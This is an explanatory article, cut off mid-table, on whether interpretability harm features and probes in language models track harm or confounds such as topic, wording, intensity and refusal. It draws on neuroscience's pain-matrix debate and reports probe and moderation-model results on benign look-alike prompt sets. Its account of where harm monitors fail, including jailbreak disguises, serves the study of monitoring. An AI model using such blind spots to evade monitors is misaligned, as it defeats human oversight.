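# Testing whether interpretability features tell harmful inputs from benign look-alikes

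## What a harm feature is and why a strong response proves little

A language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them step by step, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. Interpretability is the study of these internal numbers. Researchers have found patterns in them, called harm features, that respond strongly to harmful text, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and weakly to ordinary text.

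A monitor could use a harm feature to flag a dangerous request before the model answers it. A feature that tracked harm itself would also be evidence that the model represents harm separately from the refusals its developers trained it to give. But a strong response to a harmful request doesn't show that a feature tracks harm. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful and alarming, it is about explosives, and the model will probably decline it. A feature that tracked any one of these properties could respond to that request in the same way.

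### Activations and the residual stream

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a starting list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list on its own. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that for layer *l*

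*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel through which the model's parts exchange information. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token.

Because attention carries information forward, the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that activations also carry information about the tokens the model is about to write. Words, topic, tone and intended reply are all summed into the same list of numbers.

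Researchers also have to choose which token positions to read. Zhao and colleagues read the last token of the user's instruction and, separately, the last of the formatting tokens that a chat system adds after it. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, mostly takes the largest value that each entry of the list reaches anywhere in the prompt. Any harm direction found in a model is therefore specific to a layer and a reading rule.

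### Probes and SAE features

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, here harmful or harmless, from activations. Many probes are logistic regressions. An even simpler recipe needs only two averages:

*w* = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

The result, *w*, has as many entries as an activation, so it is a direction in activation space, called the mean-difference direction. Multiplying each entry of a new prompt's activation by the matching entry of *w* and adding the products gives the prompt's score. This score is the activation's projection, which measures how far it extends along *w*. Llorente-Saguer first divides *w* by its length and Zhao and colleagues do not, but this only rescales every score by the same factor and does not change their order.

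The second kind of signal is learned without labels. Single entries of an activation, or neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to split activations into cleaner components. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. Their autoencoder computes a strength for each of its features by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adding a constant, and setting the result to zero if it is negative. It then approximates the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Training penalises both the error in this approximation and the total strength of the features in use, and the second penalty encourages the use of few features per token. The largest version had about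 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

The autoencoder learns its features without labels, and a researcher names each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is strongest. Templeton and colleagues named some of theirs for dangerous or criminal content, and they caution against reading much into the mere existence of such features. The name "harm" comes from the labels on the training prompts for a probe and from someone's reading of a few examples for an SAE feature, and it can be wrong in either case.

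### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Here are ten prompts with invented scores on some harm direction.

| Prompt | Label | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How do I build a pipe bomb? | harmful | 9 |
| Write an email that tricks people out of their passwords | harmful | 8 |
| How do I steal a parked car? | harmful | 7 |
| Help me blackmail a colleague | harmful | 6 |
| How do I sharpen a kitchen knife? | harmless | 5 |
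| How do I unblock a drain? | harmless | 4 |
| Plan a charity whose donations end up with me | harmful | 3 |
| Suggest a name for a cat | harmless | 2 |
| Turn this list into a table | harmless | 1 |
| Convert five miles to kilometres | harmless | 0 |

A monitor flags any prompt that scores above a set threshold. With a threshold of 5, it flags four of the five harmful prompts, a true-positive rate of 80%, and none of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0%. With a threshold of 2, it also flags the crooked charity prompt, so the true-positive rate rises to 100%, but it wrongly flags the knife and drain prompts, and the false-positive rate rises to 40%.

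The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Google's introductory lesson *Classification* explains that the area under it is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The table contains 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in 23 of them (the charity prompt scores below the knife and drain prompts), so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1.

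A high AUROC does not show how well a monitor will work in deployment, where it runs at a single threshold and most inputs are harmless. Llorente-Saguer therefore also reports the true-positive rate at the threshold where 1% of harmless prompts trigger a false alarm. Ten prompts are far too few to measure this, because with five harmless ones the false-positive rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

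### What else differs between a bomb request and an ordinary one

An AUROC depends on both the signal and the comparison set. Suppose we keep the five harmful prompts above, with their scores, but replace the harmless ones with questions about how miners use dynamite (8.5), how to recognise a fraudulent email (7.5), how to get into one's own locked car (6.5), what counts as blackmail (5.5) and how charities report their income (2). The direction is unchanged, but the harmful prompt now scores higher in only 15 of 25 pairs. The AUROC drops to 0.60, and a threshold of 5 flags 80% of the harmful prompts and 80% of the harmless ones. Each harmful prompt still scores higher than its own counterpart, by a point or less, so this imaginary signal responds a little to harm but much more to the subject.

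The new harmless prompts are benign look-alikes, which share words, topic, form or intensity with harmful ones. Prompts about cat names or unit conversions are easy negatives because they differ from the harmful prompts in many ways besides harm.

The formula for the mean-difference direction shows why easy negatives are a problem for building a harm feature as well as for testing one. Barez and colleagues set out the linear representation hypothesis, which in its strong form treats an activation as approximately a sum of directions, one per concept, each multiplied by how strongly the prompt expresses that concept. (They call it a useful approximation in some settings, not a law.) Under that assumption, subtracting one average from another gives

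*w* ≈ sum over all concepts of (average strength in harmful prompts − average strength in harmless prompts) × the concept's direction

Concepts that are equally strong in both sets cancel, and every other concept contributes to *w* in proportion to how much its strength differs between them. If the harmful prompts mention weapons and the harmless ones don't, *w* includes the direction for weapons, whatever the researcher calls *w*. Logistic regression has the same problem, because any property that correlates with the label helps predict it.

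For example, one common pair of training sets uses AdvBench for harmful inputs and Alpaca for harmless ones. AdvBench is a collection of 520 direct harmful instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* to teach a model to follow instructions in general, using 52,000 tasks that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. Nobody designed Alpaca as a control for AdvBench, so a direction that separates the two could be responding to harm, or to any of the following.

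- Vocabulary. Some words turn up mainly in harmful prompts. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, give the example of "kill", which is mostly a sign of an unsafe prompt in their training data and is innocent in a question about killing a computer process.
- Topic. Explosives, drugs and fraud are the subject of many harmful requests, and also of chemistry lessons, medical advice and bank warnings.
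- Phrasing and format. Prompts differ in length, in politeness, and in whether they give an order or ask a question.
- Source dataset. Two collections by different makers differ in habits that have nothing to do with content. Llorente-Saguer strips the final punctuation from every prompt because AdvBench and Alpaca differ in it so regularly that a classifier could nearly separate them on that alone.
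- Emotional intensity. A plan to kill people is vivid and frightening, and a request to reformat a list is neither. But a harmless account of a shipwreck can be as intense as a threat.
- The plan to refuse. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, so "harmful" and "about to be refused" largely coincide. Llorente-Saguer notes that the same subtraction, at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, yields what other researchers call the refusal direction.

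These explanations can all be true at once, and the formula suggests that a mixture is usual. A larger response to AdvBench doesn't distinguish between them, because all of them predict it. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when a cell fires at one kind of picture, and have criteria for deciding what it responds to. The cleanest remedy would be to compare a matched pair of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that are alike in everything except the harm. All the other terms in the sum would then cancel, though real pairs only approximate this.

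### Prompt sets with benign look-alikes

Interpretability researchers take most of their harder comparisons from four collections that were built mostly to detect or correct excessive refusal in models.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand for *XSTest*, covering ten types that include words with a second, innocent meaning, figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions and historical events. They added 200 unsafe contrasts by making the smallest edit that would turn a safe prompt unsafe, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. This is close to a matched pair, though the edit also changes the topic from computing to people. All XSTest prompts are questions, while AdvBench consists of instructions, so comparing XSTest's safe prompts with AdvBench reintroduces the difference in phrasing.

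*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is far larger. One language model wrote toxic prompts in ten categories and rewrote each into safe prompts that still sound bad, and three other models voted on whether the rewrites were safe. About 80,000 passed, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 2% of those are toxic. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts and a hard subset of about 1,000 safe prompts that several leading models refused. Because the hard subset was selected for refusals, a signal for the plan to refuse could easily be mistaken there for a signal that wrongly marks harmless prompts as harmful.

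In JailbreakBench, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) pair each of 100 misuse requests with a benign request on the same topic. This mostly rules out topic as the explanation when a feature responds more strongly to the harmful requests. They concede that some of the benign requests are borderline and that model providers might disagree about whether to refuse them. Because 18% of the harmful requests come from AdvBench, a test of a probe trained on AdvBench may include some of its training examples.

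The last set, WildJailbreak, includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as a role-play or a joke, to get it past a model's safety training. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the set, which has 262,000 pairs of prompt and response. The prompts are either harmful or benign, and either plain or in jailbreak style. Researchers can use the benign jailbreak-style prompts to check whether a signal responds to the disguise instead of the harmfulness of the request.

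### Three things called harm

The claim that "the feature responds to harm" would be ambiguous even if every rival explanation were ruled out, because people use "harm" for at least three properties of a text.

One kind of input is a request for help that would let somebody do damage. Another is a description of someone being harmed, as in a news report or a history lesson. The third is harm directed at a party to the conversation, as when a user writes that an ex-partner is threatening to kill her, or tells the model that it is worthless and will be deleted tonight.

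The three can easily occur separately. One JailbreakBench pair contrasts a request to plan a fake charity for personal gain with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. Only the first seeks harmful help, and it could do so in the bland language of a business plan, without mentioning a victim. The second is about real wrongdoing but doesn't help anyone commit it. XSTest's historical questions, such as one about what happened on the Trail of Tears, bring up mass suffering but ask only for facts. The woman with the threatening ex-partner asks for help that a model should give, and her message may contain more violence than the request for a charity plan.

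A feature may track one of these properties and ignore the others. One that responded to descriptions of suffering would respond to the question about the Trail of Tears but not to the fake charity. All the sets above use their labels in the first sense, so both results would count as errors on XSTest or JailbreakBench, even though the feature would be tracking a kind of harm.

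## What neuroscience requires of a selective response

The fusiform face area is a small region of the human brain that becomes more active when a person looks at a face than at a house. It is a standard example of a brain region that represents something. But the contrast with houses alone could not show that it represents faces, because faces and houses differ in many ways. Similarly, a request for a bomb differs from a request for a cat's name in more than harmfulness.

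*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for such claims by four criteria. A response is sensitive to a property if it carries information about that property, as when activity in the face area can be used to tell whether a person is looking at a face. It is specific to the property if it mostly changes only when the property changes. It is invariant to other properties if they make no difference to it once the property of interest is fixed, so a face seen from the side or in dim light gets the same response as one seen from the front in bright light. It is functional if later processing uses it, for instance when the person reports seeing a face.

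Early brain imaging studies showed sensitivity by comparing the region's responses to faces and to other objects. The region responded to faces from the front and the side, which suggests invariance, and it did not respond to houses, which suggests specificity. Pohl and colleagues are cautious about both inferences because they rest on a failure to find a difference.

### The formulas

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance have definitions in information theory. Let *s* be the property of interest, *n* some other property and *r* the response. The basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty about a variable:

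*H*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*xᵢ*) log *p*(*xᵢ*)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. *H*(*x* | *y*) is the average uncertainty about *x* that remains for someone who knows *y*. The mutual information *I*(*x*; *y*) = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | *y*) is the amount by which knowing *y* reduces uncertainty about *x*. Pohl and colleagues then define:

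- sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)
- specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*)
- invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*)

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the property that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's variability that the property explains. Invariance is the share of the response's variability when *s* is held fixed that *n* does not explain.

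Suppose two features in a language model, A and B, respond as follows to four equally common kinds of text. The numbers are invented.

| Text | Feature A | Feature B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm, benign | 1 | 1 |
| Intense, benign | 5 | 1.5 |
| Calm, harmful | 1.5 | 5 |
| Intense, harmful | 6 | 5.5 |

Half the texts are harmful, so *H*(*s*) is 1 bit. If every text of a given kind produced the response in the table, B would take four values equally often, and *H*(*r*) would be 2 bits. Anyone who knew B's response would know whether the text was harmful, so *I*(*s*; *r*) is 1 bit. B's sensitivity to harm is 1, and its specificity is 1/2, because intensity accounts for the other half of its variability. Its invariance to intensity is 0, because intensity explains all the variation in B's response within the harmful texts and within the benign ones.

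Feature A gets the same three values, although it responds mostly to intensity. Entropy depends on how many different responses there are and how often each occurs, not on how far apart they are. Distance matters only when responses vary within each kind of text, because a gap of half a unit is then much easier to miss than a gap of four units.

Researchers rarely compute these ratios directly, since entropies are hard to estimate for continuous responses. They usually estimate sensitivity from how well a classifier predicts the property from the response, and specificity from how well a model predicts the response from the property. A probe is a classifier that predicts the property from the response, so its accuracy is evidence of sensitivity. It usually underestimates sensitivity, because a better classifier might extract more information. Probe accuracy is evidence of specificity or invariance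 only if the test inputs were chosen to test for them.

Functionality has no formula because it is a causal notion. A brain area could pick up stray activity from the face area and carry the same information without contributing to anything, and the same could be true of a selective feature in a language model. The best evidence for functionality comes from interventions. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments on a part of the monkey brain that responds to moving objects. Electrically stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion biased the animals' reports towards that direction, and damage to the area impaired their perception of motion.

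### Holding the rival property fixed

All of these measures depend on which properties the researcher considers. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experimenter who looks for a brain response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety that tends to be red when ripe and is green when unripe. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness. The experimenter can separate the two by using a variety that can be green when ripe, because among green apples a response to colour carries no information about ripeness.

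The corresponding formulas hold *n* fixed:

- conditional sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r* | *n*) / *H*(*s* | *n*)
- conditional specificity = *I*(*s*; *r* | *n*) / *H*(*r* | *n*)

These measures cannot make up for a badly chosen set of texts. If every harmful text is intense and every harmless one is calm, intensity determines the label, so *H*(*s* | *n*) is 0 and conditional sensitivity is 0/0, which is undefined. The researcher needs different texts. Neuroscientists who study how the brain registers the number of dots in a picture design their pictures so that number, dot size and spacing vary as independently as possible, although these are correlated in nature.

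Even this group of researchers has changed what it means by "specificity". In *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023) call a response specific to one property with respect to another if it still changes with the first when the second is held constant. In their example, a person judges the tilt of a striped pattern. Low contrast makes people less certain of the tilt, so a neural response to uncertainty should change with contrast, but it should also change with uncertainty when contrast stays the same. This is close to what the 2026 paper calls conditional sensitivity. By the earlier definition, both A and B are specific to harm with respect to intensity, because harmful text raises both at either level of intensity. Only the later, unconditional definition requires harm to be the main thing that changes the response.

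Sensitivity and specificity have yet other meanings in diagnostic medicine, where sensitivity is the true-positive rate and specificity is the true-negative rate, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Many papers on classifiers follow the medical usage. A classifier can have 99% specificity in that sense on a particular set of inputs and hardly any in the sense used by Pohl and colleagues. Feature A is an example once its responses are noisy.

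### Measuring the distance between responses

A standard measure of how well a response separates two groups is d-prime, the difference between their means divided by their common standard deviation:

*d*′ = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / *σ*

If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, d-prime determines the AUROC. Take one random response from each group and subtract. The difference is itself normally distributed, with mean *μ*₁ − *μ*₂ and standard deviation *σ*√2, because the variances add. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

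AUROC = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Now let A and B have the means in the table above and a standard deviation of 1 within each kind of text.

| Comparison | A: *d*′ | A: AUROC | B: *d*′ | B: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intense harmful against calm benign | 5 | 0.9998 | 4.5 | 0.9993 |
| Intense harmful against intense benign | 1 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.998 |
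| Calm harmful against calm benign | 0.5 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.998 |
| Calm harmful against intense benign | −3.5 | 0.007 | 3.5 | 0.993 |

A researcher who compared only intense harmful text with calm benign text would prefer feature A to feature B. When both texts are highly intense, A's d-prime drops to 1, while B's barely changes. When the harmful text is calm and the benign text is intense, A nearly always ranks the benign text higher.

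Suppose the researcher uses A and B as monitors and sets each threshold halfway between the two means in the first comparison, which is 3.5 for A and 3.25 for B. On those texts, A makes fewer than 1% errors of either kind, so in medical terms its sensitivity and specificity are both above 99%. But at the same threshold, A flags 93% of intense benign texts and only 2% of calm harmful ones, while B flags 4% of the intense benign texts and 96% of the calm harmful ones.

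Pohl and colleagues mention the proportion of variance explained as a common stand-in for specificity. When the four kinds of text appear in equal numbers, harm explains about 2.5% of the variance of A and 79% of the variance of B. A still responds slightly to harm at both levels of intensity, and with enough matched pairs this effect would be statistically significant. A significant difference on matched pairs therefore shows only that a feature responds to harm to some degree. Finding out whether it is mostly a harm feature requires comparing the size of that difference with the effect of everything else.

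The formula linking d-prime to AUROC fails when responses are far from normally distributed, as with SAE features, which are zero on most inputs. AUROC can be computed from ranked pairs without assuming normality, but it is nearly useless for comparing two very good signals because both score just below 1.

### The dispute over the brain's pain matrix

Neuroscientists have argued over a real version of this example for more than a decade. Painful stimuli reliably activate a set of brain regions that includes the thalamus, the somatosensory cortices (which process touch), the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, and this activity usually increases as the pain gets worse. Many researchers therefore called the set the pain matrix and treated its activity as a sign of pain. Some used it to infer that minimally conscious patients can feel pain, and such scans have been used as legal evidence.

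But pain also grabs attention. In *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the pain matrix*, Mouraux and colleagues (2011) argued that most of the response reflects this property, called salience, whatever causes it. They scanned 14 volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. The volunteers received painful pricks, painless touches, sounds and visual stimuli in random order. On average, they rated the salience of the painful stimuli at 6.1 and the others at between 5.0 and 5.2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

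All four kinds of stimulus produced very similar responses in the thalamus, insula, cingulate cortex and secondary somatosensory cortex. Very few places responded only to pain. In the five regions where Mouraux and colleagues tested the relationship, salience ratings explained 27% to 50% of the variation in response size, regardless of which sense was stimulated.

Fourteen people are too few to establish that the stimuli were equally salient, and pain produced larger responses than the painless stimuli in several regions. But this difference depended on salience, and it reversed when participants found the painful stimulus less salient than the painless ones. In a second experiment, the volunteers heard only sounds. Most were the same tone, and the rare sounds that differed activated largely the same network. Nobody expected pain in that experiment, so anticipation could not explain the result.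 Mouraux and colleagues point out that the correlation with felt pain is compatible with a pain-specific network but does not establish one.

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, looked for something more selective in overlapping regions. They gave each small cube of brain tissue in the scan a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of activity predicted how much pain people reported. Computing this sum for a new scan is the same as projecting an activation onto a direction. They tested the signature in four studies with 114 people in total. Their discriminability figures are effect sizes that assume normally distributed responses, much like d-prime.

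| Comparison | AUROC | Discriminability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Painful heat against painless warmth | 0.95 | 2.69 |
| Painful heat against waiting for it | 0.99 | 3.69 |
| Painful heat against recalling it | 0.96 | 2.35 |
| Painful heat against a photograph of an ex-partner | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| Strong against mild painless warmth | 0.79 | 1.31 |
| Photograph of an ex-partner against one of a friend | 0.57 | 0.31 |

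The photographs were a test of social pain. Forty people who still felt intensely rejected after a recent breakup looked at pictures of their former partner and of a close friend. The rejection and the heat caused similar levels of negative feeling, so a signature of general distress should have responded to both. The pain signature hardly distinguished the ex-partner from the friend. However, it did separate strong warmth from mild warmth. Neither hurt, so a pure pain signal would have scored 0.5, which is chance. Wager and colleagues accept that the signature partly reflects the intensity of bodily stimulation. But in trials with painful heat, it still predicted reported pain after they controlled for temperature.

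The signature's accuracy also depended on the kind of test. With a threshold from an earlier study, it flagged 85% of the painful scans and 27% of the ex-partner scans. Given two scans from the same person, it identified the painful one 95% of the time.

In the last study, participants received the opioid painkiller remifentanil while exposed to heat. The signature's response fell by 53% at the drug's highest concentration, whether or not participants knew they were getting it. This is good evidence that the signature follows pain as well as temperature, but it isn't evidence of functionality, because the drug acts widely in the nervous system.

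The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mouraux and colleagues mapped which regions became active and how strongly. Wager and colleagues used finer patterns of activity, which distinguished physical pain from social rejection in an average of 78% of paired comparisons, even within single regions that both activated. However, Wager and colleagues did not include a loud sound or bright light that participants rated as equally salient, so they did not repeat the comparison that had cast doubt on whether the response was specific to pain.

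Later studies came closer to it. In *Brain regions preferentially responding to transient and iso-intense painful or tactile stimuli* (2019), the painful and tactile stimuli were equally intense, and nearly all areas that responded to both also tracked perceived intensity, whether the stimulus was painful or tactile. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* (2019) used painful and painless stimuli of similar intensity and salience, and reports some patterns related to pain and others related to intensity. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* (2019) claims selectivity for one region in its title. In *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* (2020), brain activity during pain matched the signature itself about four times as strongly as it matched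 a signature of social rejection, and 12 times as strongly as it matched one of negative emotion.

Neuroscientists now distinguish between responding preferentially to pain and responding only to pain. An earlier study, *The Human Operculo-Insular Cortex Is Pain-Preferentially but Not Pain-Exclusively Activated* (2012), had found no region that responded to pain alone. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a review from June 2026, still cites responses to painless but salient stimuli as a reason to doubt that the brain has a dedicated pain system. Some patterns of activity do distinguish pain from equally salient events, but the overall activity of the pain matrix, which researchers first took for a mark of pain, is poor evidence of it.

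### Mixed selectivity and selectivity indices

Many neurons respond to several properties at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Such a neuron is specific only to the combination. For example, parts of the parietal cortex respond to the number of items in view, but in some studies the response also depended on their size. Pohl and colleagues describe one proposed explanation, that these neurons represent a blend of number and size by default and number alone when the task requires it. If so, testing them in a single task would mislead researchers about what they can represent.

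A feature that responds to a combination of properties can also appear not to respond to harm at all. Suppose a feature is active for polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones, and inactive for the other two kinds. If all four kinds are equally common, the feature is active for half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity to harm is 0 and a researcher who pooled polite and rude requests would miss it. Among polite requests alone, it identifies the harmful ones perfectly, so a researcher who tested only polite requests would mistake it for an excellent harm detector. Pohl and colleagues work through an abstract version of this case and conclude that such a response represents only the relation between the two properties, not either property itself.

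Researchers often compress the result of such tests into a selectivity index, a single number for how exclusively a unit responds to one thing. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, give a clear example. They studied TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables, using records from hospital emergency departments and treating diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each neuron and concept they calculated

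surprisal = −log(share of neurons that are at least as informative about the concept)

selectivity = surprisal for this concept / sum of surprisals for all the concepts tested

The highest selectivity they measured was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. Its surprisal of 6.13 means that only five of the network's 2,304 neurons, including this one, were at least as informative about the code. They report finding no "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one concept and almost nothing else.

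The denominator covers only the concepts on the researcher's list, and Knauer and Rodner warn that shorter lists tend to give higher values. Adding one more concept that the same neuron was tied to just as strongly would have lowered its selectivity from 0.73 to 0.42 without any change in the neuron. A harm feature's index can be inflated in the same way if the feature is tested only against easy negatives.

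The number of candidates also affects how easy a test is to pass. Walker and colleagues note that some brain-imaging studies count a test as passed if any one of many regions shows the expected correlation, which is much more likely than finding it in a region named in advance. A researcher who searches an autoencoder's 34 million features for the most harm-selective one will find an impressive result partly by luck, and should check that feature on prompts not used in the search.

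### How far the comparison with language models goes

A probe is what neuroscientists call a decoding model, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list weaknesses that apply in both fields. Besides the problem of correlated properties, a very flexible probe may perform computations that the network does not, and some researchers gauge this risk by training probes on arbitrary labels. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Mixed selectivity has a counterpart in neural networks too, which interpretability researchers call polysemanticity.

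Intervention is often the hardest criterion to test in a brain, but it is far easier to test in a language model. Most of the direct-intervention experiments that Pohl and colleagues cite required invasive work on monkeys. Anyone with a language model's weights can change one direction in one layer, leave everything else alone and run the same prompt again.

A brain responds differently each time it sees the same picture, and averaging over repeated trials makes the response clearer. A language model, by contrast, produces the same activations for the same prompt, apart from rounding errors, so the standard deviation in d-prime comes entirely from differences between prompts. If the harmful prompts are nearly identical to each other, and so are the harmless ones, almost any difference between the two groups will give a large d-prime. Comparing d-prime values from different prompt sets therefore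 makes little sense.

Pohl and colleagues point out that processing can never add information about the input, and that sophisticated classifiers can already read an object's category from early visual areas. Later areas put that information in a more convenient form, in which the response is more specific to the category and depends less on angle or position. Likewise, anything a model can work out about a prompt's harmfulness from the prompt alone depends on the words in it, and a powerful enough classifier could predict the label from those words without using any activations. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what the model has computed, unless the probe is simple and the benign inputs are hard to tell from harmful ones.

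The comparison is weakest on what counts as a correct answer. Pain is a state of the person in the scanner, who can rate it, and the volunteers in the 2011 experiment also rated salience for themselves. Harm is a property of a request and its likely use, so the label has to come from outside the model, and people disagree about borderline cases. Intensity ratings also have to come from outside the model. Researchers can match harmful and harmless texts on people's ratings of intensity, but texts with equal ratings could still differ in whatever the model computes about intensity.

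## How probes score on benign look-alikes

Probes need few examples to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in 12 small models from four families, using 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, then used 50 more of each to choose the layer. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. Some came from XSTest, JailbreakBench and HarmBench (another collection of harmful requests), which were not used for fitting.

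The most successful method started from the mean-difference direction and adjusted it in small steps to increase

*U*(*w*) = average of σ(*w* · (*x*⁺ − *x*⁻))

Here *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are the activations on a harmful and a harmless training prompt, the average runs over all such pairs, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A term is close to 1 when the harmful prompt scores well above the harmless one, so *U* is a smoothed version of the AUROC. The resulting direction had an average AUROC of 0.982 over the 12 models. The plain mean-difference direction, which differed from it by only 9° on average, had an AUROC of 0.975.

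At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the mean-difference direction caught 70.6% of the harmful prompts and the adjusted direction caught 79.7%, so a monitor using the adjusted direction would still miss about a fifth of them.

### Why AUROC and the true-positive rate diverge

The AUROC is the share of harmless prompts that a harmful prompt outranks, averaged over all harmful prompts. Suppose four fifths of the harmful prompts outrank an average of 99.8% of the harmless ones, and the remaining fifth outrank an average of 92%. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 0.998 + 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.982. But if every prompt in the remaining fifth scores below the top 1% of harmless prompts, a monitor with its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate misses all of them.

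With 750 harmless prompts, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends only on the seven or eight highest scores among them. Changing those scores hardly affects the AUROC, which gives every harmless prompt the same weight.

Small differences in AUROC also matter more near the top of the scale. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, 1% of harmless scores lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so

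true-positive rate at 1% false positives = Φ(*d*′ − 2.33)

When AUROC falls from 0.982 to 0.975, the corresponding d-prime falls from 2.97 to 2.77 and the corresponding true-positive rate falls by about seven percentage points, from 74% to 67%. The measured true-positive rate fell by nine points.

The same thing happens with classifiers that read the text directly. ShieldGemma, a moderation model with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on Llorente-Saguer's test set but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives. When the benign prompts came only from Alpaca, it caught 80% to 95%, depending on the source of the harmful prompts, but against XSTest's safe prompts it caught only 15% to 31%. Two other moderation models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, caught more than the probe on the full set, at 93% and 99.6%. The text therefore contains enough information to do much better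 than ShieldGemma or the probe.

XSTest had the opposite effect on the probe. AUROC for HarmBench's harmful prompts rose from 0.961 against Alpaca to 0.979 against XSTest, and it also rose for the other harmful sets. This may be because XSTest's prompts are questions, which a direction that partly tracks phrasing would separate more easily from harmful instructions. A probe's high AUROC on AdvBench against XSTest is therefore weak evidence that it can tell harmful prompts from benign ones that contain alarming words.

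A near-perfect AUROC also doesn't identify a unique harm feature in a model. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction fitted to the largest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens with one fitted to the last token's activations. The two directions were about 73° apart, where 0° means identical and 90° means nothing in common. Yet each averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of activations it was fitted to and at least 0.94 on the other kind.

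Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from every activation and fitted new probes. AUROC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.60 and 0.80 for the last-token reading, but changed by no more than 0.02 for the maximum-value reading. The harm signal in each reading is concentrated along a single direction, which differs between the two. These measurements can't show whether the two directions reflect one underlying feature or two.

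### Look-alikes that share alarming words

XSTest better tests whether a probe relies on alarming words when both the harmful and the harmless prompts come from it, because its unsafe prompts repeat much of the alarming vocabulary of its safe ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on XSTest in four base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Tsatsos grouped each type of safe prompt with its unsafe contrasts, trained on seven of the eight groups and tested on the eighth. A probe tested on prompts about killing a process and killing a person had therefore seen neither kind in training.

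Tsatsos also trained the same kind of classifier on the text alone, representing each prompt by how often short strings of characters occur in it. This text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, and versions that counted whole words reached 0.68. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 and beat the text classifier in all eight groups and all four models, so counting alarming words can't explain their scores.

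The advantage shrank on OR-Bench. For each model, Tsatsos trained a probe on all of XSTest and tested it on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless but dangerous-sounding ones from OR-Bench, along with 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The third column of this table gives the AUROC for separating OR-Bench's toxic prompts from its harmless ones, and the last three columns give the share of each kind of prompt that the probe flagged at its default threshold.

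| Base model | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic | Harmless but dangerous-sounding | Ordinary |
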